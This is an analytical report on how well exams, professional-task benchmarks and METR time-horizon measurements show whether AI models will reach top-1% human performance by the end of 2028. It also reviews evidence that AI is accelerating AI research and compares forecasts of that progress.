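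The bar exam leaves out much of a lawyer's job. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, point out that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts, research novel issues or negotiate. Martínez adds that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general legal principles, not the law of any particular US state. He also thinks the exam makes GPT-4 look more capable than it is, because the model retained so much of its training text that it was in effect taking a closed-book exam as an open-book one.

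### How well bar exam scores predict lawyers' work

The most direct evidence comes from a study of lawyers in Nevada. Researchers contacted 1,414 who had taken the Nevada bar exam between 2014 and early 2020 and had since joined the state's bar, and 524 took part. Each participant was asked to name two supervisors, two peers and a judge, who rated the participant from 1 to 5 on skills such as legal reasoning and clear writing. The researchers compared these ratings with each participant's score on their first attempt at the exam.

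The score explained no more than 12% of the variation in ratings from any group, so the correlation was at most about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12). After the researchers allowed for age, gender, race and time since the exam, judges' ratings were only 0.2 points higher, and supervisors' 0.1 points higher, for lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher. Peers' ratings did not differ. About half of the 84 lawyers who had failed on their first attempt received average or better ratings.

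If exam scores and job performance both follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, someone exactly at the 99th percentile on the exam (2.33 standard deviations above average) will on average be 2.33*r* standard deviations above average at work. The table uses this calculation.

| Correlation between exam and work | Typical percentile at work | Chance of being in the top 1% at work |
|---|---|---|
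| 0.35 | 79th | 5% |
| 0.6 | 92nd | 12% |
| 0.9 | 98th | 30% |

The true correlation is probably higher than the one in the Nevada data. The researchers could study only people who eventually passed, and nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5, which makes differences between lawyers harder to detect. The lawyers also chose their own raters. But even if the correlation were 0.9, far higher than any the study found, most people at the 99th percentile on the exam would not be in the top 1% at work.

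Bar exam scores seem to help somewhat in identifying the weakest lawyers. Kinsler (2017) found that Tennessee lawyers who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face professional discipline as those who passed on their first. Researchers in California also found more discipline among lawyers with lower scores, although the scores predicted it only modestly. State bars publicly discipline about one lawyer in 400 each year, so disciplinary records cannot separate a good lawyer from an excellent one. Examiners don't claim that the exam can do that either. A contributor to The Bar Examiner wrote that showing competence on the exam does not guarantee success in practice, but that a lack of competence would put clients at risk.

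To test whether distinguished lawyers do well on exams, Foster (2021) gave a simulated multiple-choice section to 16 practising lawyers who had all been named "super lawyers". None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest questions right. The sample was small and the lawyers had no reason to try hard, so the result is only suggestive.

Some states are moving away from relying on the exam alone. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) describes a route to a law licence through a portfolio of work, and cites the Nevada study as one reason to offer alternatives.

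### Questions a model may have seen before

A model can also do well on an exam because the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for matches to its exam questions, but this kind of search can miss paraphrases and translations. Researchers can instead use questions written after the training data ends, or change familiar questions in ways that someone who understands the subject should still be able to handle.

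Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", so a model could no longer pick the answer it had learned to associate with the question and had to rule out every other option. On 68 questions, all six models became less accurate. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, got six fewer right, a drop of about 9 percentage points, and OpenAI's o3-mini got 11 fewer right. Llama 3.3, which does not reason at length, got 26 fewer right, a drop of about 38 points.

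These drops are evidence that the models' performance is fragile, but they do not prove that the models had memorised the questions. Ruling out every option is harder than recognising a correct one, and doctors might also do worse on the altered version. The experiment also predates current models, and the reasoning models' smaller drops suggest that later models' scores may fall less.

A 2026 test shows that scores can still drop sharply on new questions. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company was concerned that older flaws might have appeared in training data, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may be because the recent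 flaws are harder to exploit. Even so, anyone who relied on the perfect score would have badly overestimated how Astra would do on new flaws.

### Professional tasks with expert graders

A test made of real work should be a more valid measure of job performance than an exam. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a test that covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished piece for each, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The model receives the same instructions and reference files. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the two pieces without knowing which came from the model, and judge whether one is better or both are equally good.

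The usual score is the share of tasks on which the model's work wins or ties. The first two figures in the table come from Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*, and the last four from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | just over 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | just under 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
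| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

This is the strongest evidence that exam-level skill carries over to professional work. It comes from OpenAI, which sells AI models, but the first results ranked a competitor's model above OpenAI's own.

A win rate of 84.9% is not the same as a rank at the 85th percentile. Suppose the quality of work depends equally on the professional's skill and on how well that task happens to go. Someone at the 99th percentile of skill would beat a randomly chosen colleague only about 91% of the time, and a win rate of 85% would put a model at about the 96th percentile. But OpenAI's figure includes ties. If ties made up 20 percentage points of it and each counted as half a win, the model would be at about the 88th percentile. The best models could therefore be fairly close to the top 1% on tasks of this kind, or well short of it.

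More recent results are mixed. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra do not include a GDPval score, but Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent evaluator, ran its own adaptation of the test and rated Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the formula used for chess and Codeforces ratings, that gap means Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, however, OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra and 83.0% for Sol. Astra's higher exam score did not come with better work on Artificial Analysis's test, perhaps because Astra took only 24 turns per task while Sol took 45.

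### Complete freelance projects

AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects from the freelance market in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects, or about 25 hours each. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Human evaluators then decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's version.

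The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index first came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects in 240. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) Some of the rise may come from a better set-up, since the researchers added a second agent to criticise the first one's work and allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, three times the default.

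GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap comes more from the kind of work than from the scoring rules, since both tests count work that is at least as good as a professional's. GDPval tasks largely involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets, which suit a language model, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require 3D models, animation or audio. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a convincing picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

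Freelance projects also have many parts, and a client may reject all of the work because one part is bad. A model that did each of ten independent parts acceptably 85% of the time would get the whole project right about 20% of the time. Office work has the same problem when it is marked strictly. Artificial Analysis found that Astra met every requirement on 31% of its attempts at GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents.

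Project length alone does not seem to explain why the models fail. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A person who can do a long and difficult project can usually do a short one in the same field, but this pattern does not hold for the models.

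The bathroom project also shows why measuring work is hard. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models, whose combined success rate was 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators gave it. Detecting a fake picture requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, and current AI judges, like AI workers, struggle to operate the software.

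Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to come with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could replace a profession. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that such tests don't capture how one task at work often depends on others, how goals change along the way, or how colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. OpenAI acknowledges the same limitation in GDPval, where the model gets one attempt and cannot revise its work after feedback. In practice, a lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right document to write.

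### Work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish data on how well their models do their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how AI agents contribute to the company's research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI sorted the agents' activity into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Agents took on more programming and experiments during 2026, and their success rates generally rose, but they still did little high-level planning.

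In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these data, a November update from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's time-horizon tests were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. His OpenAI figure is already more generous than the company's own, because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his main conclusions.

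Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert who knows the field might be as much as ten times faster. An eight-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take an OpenAI researcher 48 minutes. Naam accepts this, but replies that the gap is much more than tenfold. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark-based estimates would still be three to four times too long.

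A small change in success rates can also shift the 80% point a lot. If success fell by five percentage points each time tasks doubled in length, a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, would correspond to a difference of only 25 percentage points in success. The expert allowance alone would account for about two-thirds of that. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and may pick the awkward ones. Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmark results overstate how reliably agents do everyday research work, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap.

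*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on entire research questions instead. Agents did all the engineering in two case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they do distinguish building an experiment that works from reaching a conclusion that experts accept, skills that exams and short programming tasks tend not to measure separately.

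Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) describes METR's tests for the same weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judging what is worth doing or what counts as good, and this judgement is difficult to train with automatic checks.

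### What exam-level skill has delivered in practice

AI does not need to match the top 1% of professionals to be useful. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from US occupations. AI improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. This is evidence against the idea that models have only learned to pass exams. But the study covered only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so the result does not extend to the kinds of work that models fail at in the Remote Labor Index.

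Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. It also estimates that US consumers get $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay. Many people clearly find AI valuable, but fast and cheap work can be valuable without being excellent. OpenAI calculated that models did GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, though it left out the time people spend checking and correcting the work.

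Even within AI research, weak results on long tasks have not prevented large gains. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal measure of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders cannot easily determine which explanation is right, because the published version of METR's study is heavily redacted.

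It would be unfair to dismiss AI's exam results while accepting people's without question. Law firms also look at a new lawyer's references and supervised work, and they can try out a model in much the same way. But a firm can assume that a new lawyer has most everyday abilities, while it has to check a model's one by one. The Nevada correlation can't replace those checks, because it describes how exam scores relate to work performance in people.

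A proper test of whether a model belongs in the top 1% of lawyers would give the same cases to the model and to several hundred practising lawyers. Graders would judge the work without knowing who had produced it, and each case would continue through client questions, new facts and revisions. GDPval uses blind grading, but it compares the model with one professional per task and stops after the first draft.

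## How fast capability is growing, and what that implies for two years ahead

Tests of professional work show how good models are now, but a forecast for the end of 2028 also needs a rate of improvement. The best-known estimate comes from METR, which found that the length of software tasks leading models complete half the time grew from about four minutes in March 2023 to about 12 hours in February 2026. The doubling time is three to seven months, depending on where the trend starts. After two more years, models would complete tasks of one working month at the slowest of these rates and more than two working years at the fastest.

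### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how long its tasks take people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents then attempt each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools, and a program scores the results.

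For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is the length and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × 4^(−1/β).

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, β is 1, and the curve looks like this:

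| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

The top row is only what the formula gives, since METR does not report 99% horizons.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours; agents are usually several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

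### The record

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026 using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table gives five of these results, along with Lee's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
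| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release dates. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older set of 170 tasks, it was 165 days since 2023 instead of 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5.

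The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the record up to early 2025 overstates how much they improved. But the trend did not slow afterwards. Over the next year, the time horizon rose from one hour to 12, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every three to four months.

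The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the tasks really take twice as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

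### Why long readings are unreliable

To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Suppose it had ten 16-hour tasks and β were 1. The estimated horizon would then be 16 hours times the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Five successes would give 16 hours, seven would give 37 hours and nine would give 144 hours. With ten successes, the estimate would have no upper limit. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve seven or more of the ten tasks about 17% of the time.

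This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours, and why METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. The 80% horizon is less affected, because four hours is well within the tasks' range. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds to the alarm over Mythos Preview by pointing out that the model came close to exhausting METR's tasks only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low standard for work that has to be reliable.

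In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, they found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so artificial, and the people timed on them so few and unrepresentative, that we can learn almost nothing from the measurements about AI replacing workers. A program can score every task, mistakes have consequences in only a few, and none involve working with anyone else. These are good reasons to doubt that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of an ordinary job, but weaker reasons to doubt the growth rate, which might be similar on real work even if the horizons there are much shorter.

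OpenAI's data on its own research allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve applies with β equal to 1, the ratio of successes to failures is proportional to the horizon. That ratio grew 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones in seven months, so the horizon doubled every four to five months. Naam reports that the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasters predicted. Both results can be right if agents improved more on tasks of several hours than on short ones. Researchers may also have given agents a different mix of tasks over time.

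### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single score, so that researchers can compare models that did not all take the same tests. It uses a method from human exams that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same method to individual mathematics questions. The probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly is

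1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* shows how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

This formula does not determine the scale. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every *a*, leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because the scale is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable.

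For the same reason, a straight line on the index cannot show whether AI is improving exponentially. Suppose a model's ability θ is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years. Reported as e^θ, those values become 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55. Both scales predict the same test results, but growth is linear on the first and exponential on the second.

ECI scores are easier to interpret when converted to task length, which has a natural unit. Naam reports that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. At that rate, linear growth in ECI means exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can do. This is an observed pattern and may not hold for models beyond the range METR has tested.

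### Whether progress has sped up

METR's doubling times are shorter when measured from later starting dates, which could reflect a real acceleration or chance. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five accelerated, and the most extreme became infinite at a finite date. To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models only, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. This penalises a curve that fits the past closely but predicts badly.

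Progress sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means exponential growth, so the steeper line for reasoning models means faster exponential growth.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. Its results also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

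The three measures that sped up all focus on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so they are poor evidence of a similar acceleration in law or management. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Curves that give similar forecasts six months ahead can differ greatly at 24 months.

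### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to staff and to test results for unreleased models. In their report of 5 November, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. For well-specified tasks in general, METR's estimate is about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

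METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively credits about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models in research. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR does not think any of them can explain why it has lasted. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

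Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but depends on AI companies for access, as critics point out in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR was not simply repeating what Anthropic had already said, since it thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group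 says*.

The size of the speed-up depends on which models the analysis includes and where the trend line bends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. That explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included, and including them also raises the estimate from 1.7, Anthropic's earlier figure, to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also matches the data well. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of models already on the chart, in which case they add little independent evidence.

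A one-time jump in capability and a faster pace of growth lead to different forecasts. On dprkay's reading, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace of about 15. That faster pace would nearly halve the wait for every later milestone. If capability had instead jumped six points once and kept growing at 15 points a year, each milestone would arrive about five months earlier.

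METR adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its rivals. The economists Imas and Garicano point to faster growth in spending. This does not necessarily contradict METR's finding, since a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff without its training runs growing any faster. But the extra spending does make the 80% share for AI hard to accept without seeing the evidence.

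### Whether growth will level off

Many technologies grow exponentially for a while and then level off along an S-curve. AI progress could slow for several reasons, including the limited supply of text, the ceilings on reinforcement learning and the cost of longer reasoning. METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also notes that tiny differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

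That is a good reason not to trust any particular S-curve, but it does not show that growth will continue. In the next table, the horizon is 16 hours today and initially doubles every four months. Each row assumes a different ceiling.

| Ceiling | Horizon a year ago | Horizon today | Horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2.3 hours | 16 hours | 92 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 2.0 hours | 16 hours | 510 hours |
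| 10,000 hours | 2.0 hours | 16 hours | 930 hours |
| None | 2.0 hours | 16 hours | 1,024 hours |

The four histories are almost identical. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to tell 2.0 hours from 2.3, yet the forecasts differ elevenfold.

The best evidence against an early slowdown is METR's judgement that no major shortage of ideas, compute or data will hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this forecast, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. The forecast also covers only half of the period to the end of 2028. Capability growth could speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

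Developers might also slow down deliberately. Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not.

### Task lengths in two years

If the horizon keeps doubling every *T* months, then in *m* months it will be 2^(*m*/*T*) times as long as it is today. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

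| Doubling time | Growth in two years | 50% horizon | In full-time work | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 170 hours | 1 month | 43 hours |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 1,000 hours | 6 months | 260 hours |
| 89 days | 290-fold | 4,700 hours | more than 2 years | 1,200 hours |

Sixteen hours is probably too low a starting point for the end of 2026, since it describes a model from the spring. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimates that the most powerful models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd's figure depends on how he converted scores on Anthropic's index into task lengths. Starting from 35 hours would roughly double every 50% horizon in the table.

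Extrapolating with the same conversion gives strange results within two years. At 29 index points a year and five points per doubling, the horizon would double almost six times a year and reach about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work, after two years. No employer sets a self-contained task that long, and nobody could measure how long people take to finish one.

These figures apply to well-specified software tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. If the horizon for some other kind of work is now a hundredth of 16 hours, or about ten minutes, in two years it would be 1.7 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about ten hours with a four-month one. At the faster rate, the same model could do programming tasks that take a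 person six months, but only tasks that take about a day in the other kind of work.

### Why a task length is not a percentile

We can't tell from a horizon of 170 or 1,000 hours whether a model would be in the top 1%, because a horizon is based on how long tasks take skilled people, not on how the model's performance ranks against other people's. Most competent programmers could finish some 16-hour tasks in two days, so a model that finishes them is merely competent. Perhaps only one programmer in 100 could finish other tasks of that length. METR's horizons do not distinguish between these two kinds of task, because METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who completed it.

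The scoring also leaves out most differences in quality. A program that barely passes the automatic check usually counts the same as one an expert would admire. A model could therefore complete longer and longer tasks while producing work that the best programmers would want to rewrite.

METR could turn its time horizons into percentiles by giving the same tasks to several hundred programmers, fitting a curve to each person's results and ranking the model among them. That would be very expensive for long tasks. If 500 people each spent 170 hours on one task, the total would be 85,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person.

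A long time horizon is still relevant to whether AI could reach the top 1%. Few people could complete half of all month-long software tasks in unfamiliar projects, so a model with that ability would very probably outrank most programmers at this kind of work. METR has not measured this, however, so it remains a judgement about programmers.

### Forecasts and how they have done

Predictions about particular tests have often been right or too cautious. At the end of 2022, Katz and Bommarito predicted that a language model could pass the bar exam within "0–18 months", and GPT-4 did in March 2023. Altman suggested that a model might be the best competitive programmer by the end of 2025. This came true at that year's collegiate finals, but not at AtCoder until 2026.

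Forecasts of what drives progress have a more mixed record. Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, which did not happen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's figure for Anthropic is right, his estimate was too low.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has predicted some developments too early and others too late. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that models would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Todd estimates that models can now complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week. Naam calculates that the real research tasks agents complete are less than one-hundredth as long as the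 scenario predicted. But thezvi judges that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario.

METR's report has led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the "intelligence explosion" will probably come in 2027 after all. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. Without a deliberate slowdown, the writer would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

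These forecasts come mostly from a small group of people who know one another and read the same evidence. According to Mother Jones, even they mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than months. Ord is more sceptical and expects the cost of longer reasoning to slow progress.

Few forecasts directly address when AI will reach the top 1% of human performance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, defines artificial general intelligence by comparison with a professional at the 90th percentile. The top 1% is a higher bar, so AI could reach it later than the date forecast for artificial general intelligence, even if that forecast is correct.

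The next table shows what each view would mean for the top 1% of people in the field by the end of 2028. The entries are inferences from the forecasts, not the forecasters' own predictions.

| View | Exams and contests with checkable answers | Well-specified software tasks | Whole projects and work that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: AI automates its own research in 2027 | Yes | Yes | Likely for work done on a computer |
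| The horizon keeps doubling every four months | Yes | Likely | Possible in some fields |
| The horizon doubles every seven months | Yes | Possible | Unlikely in most fields |
| Ord: progress slows as costs rise | Yes, mostly reached already | Possible where long reasoning is worth its price | Unlikely |

The first column hardly depends on the forecast, because AI systems have already won programming contests against the best people. The last column is the least certain, and today's low scores are a weak guide to 2028. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, which multiplied the ratio of successes to failures by about seven. Another sevenfold increase in that ratio would bring the success rate to 58%, and one more would bring it to 91%. But part of the rise came from a better set-up, and such gains cannot continue indefinitely. Even at 91%, the agent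 would only match one freelancer's work on most projects, and that freelancer may not be among the best in the field.
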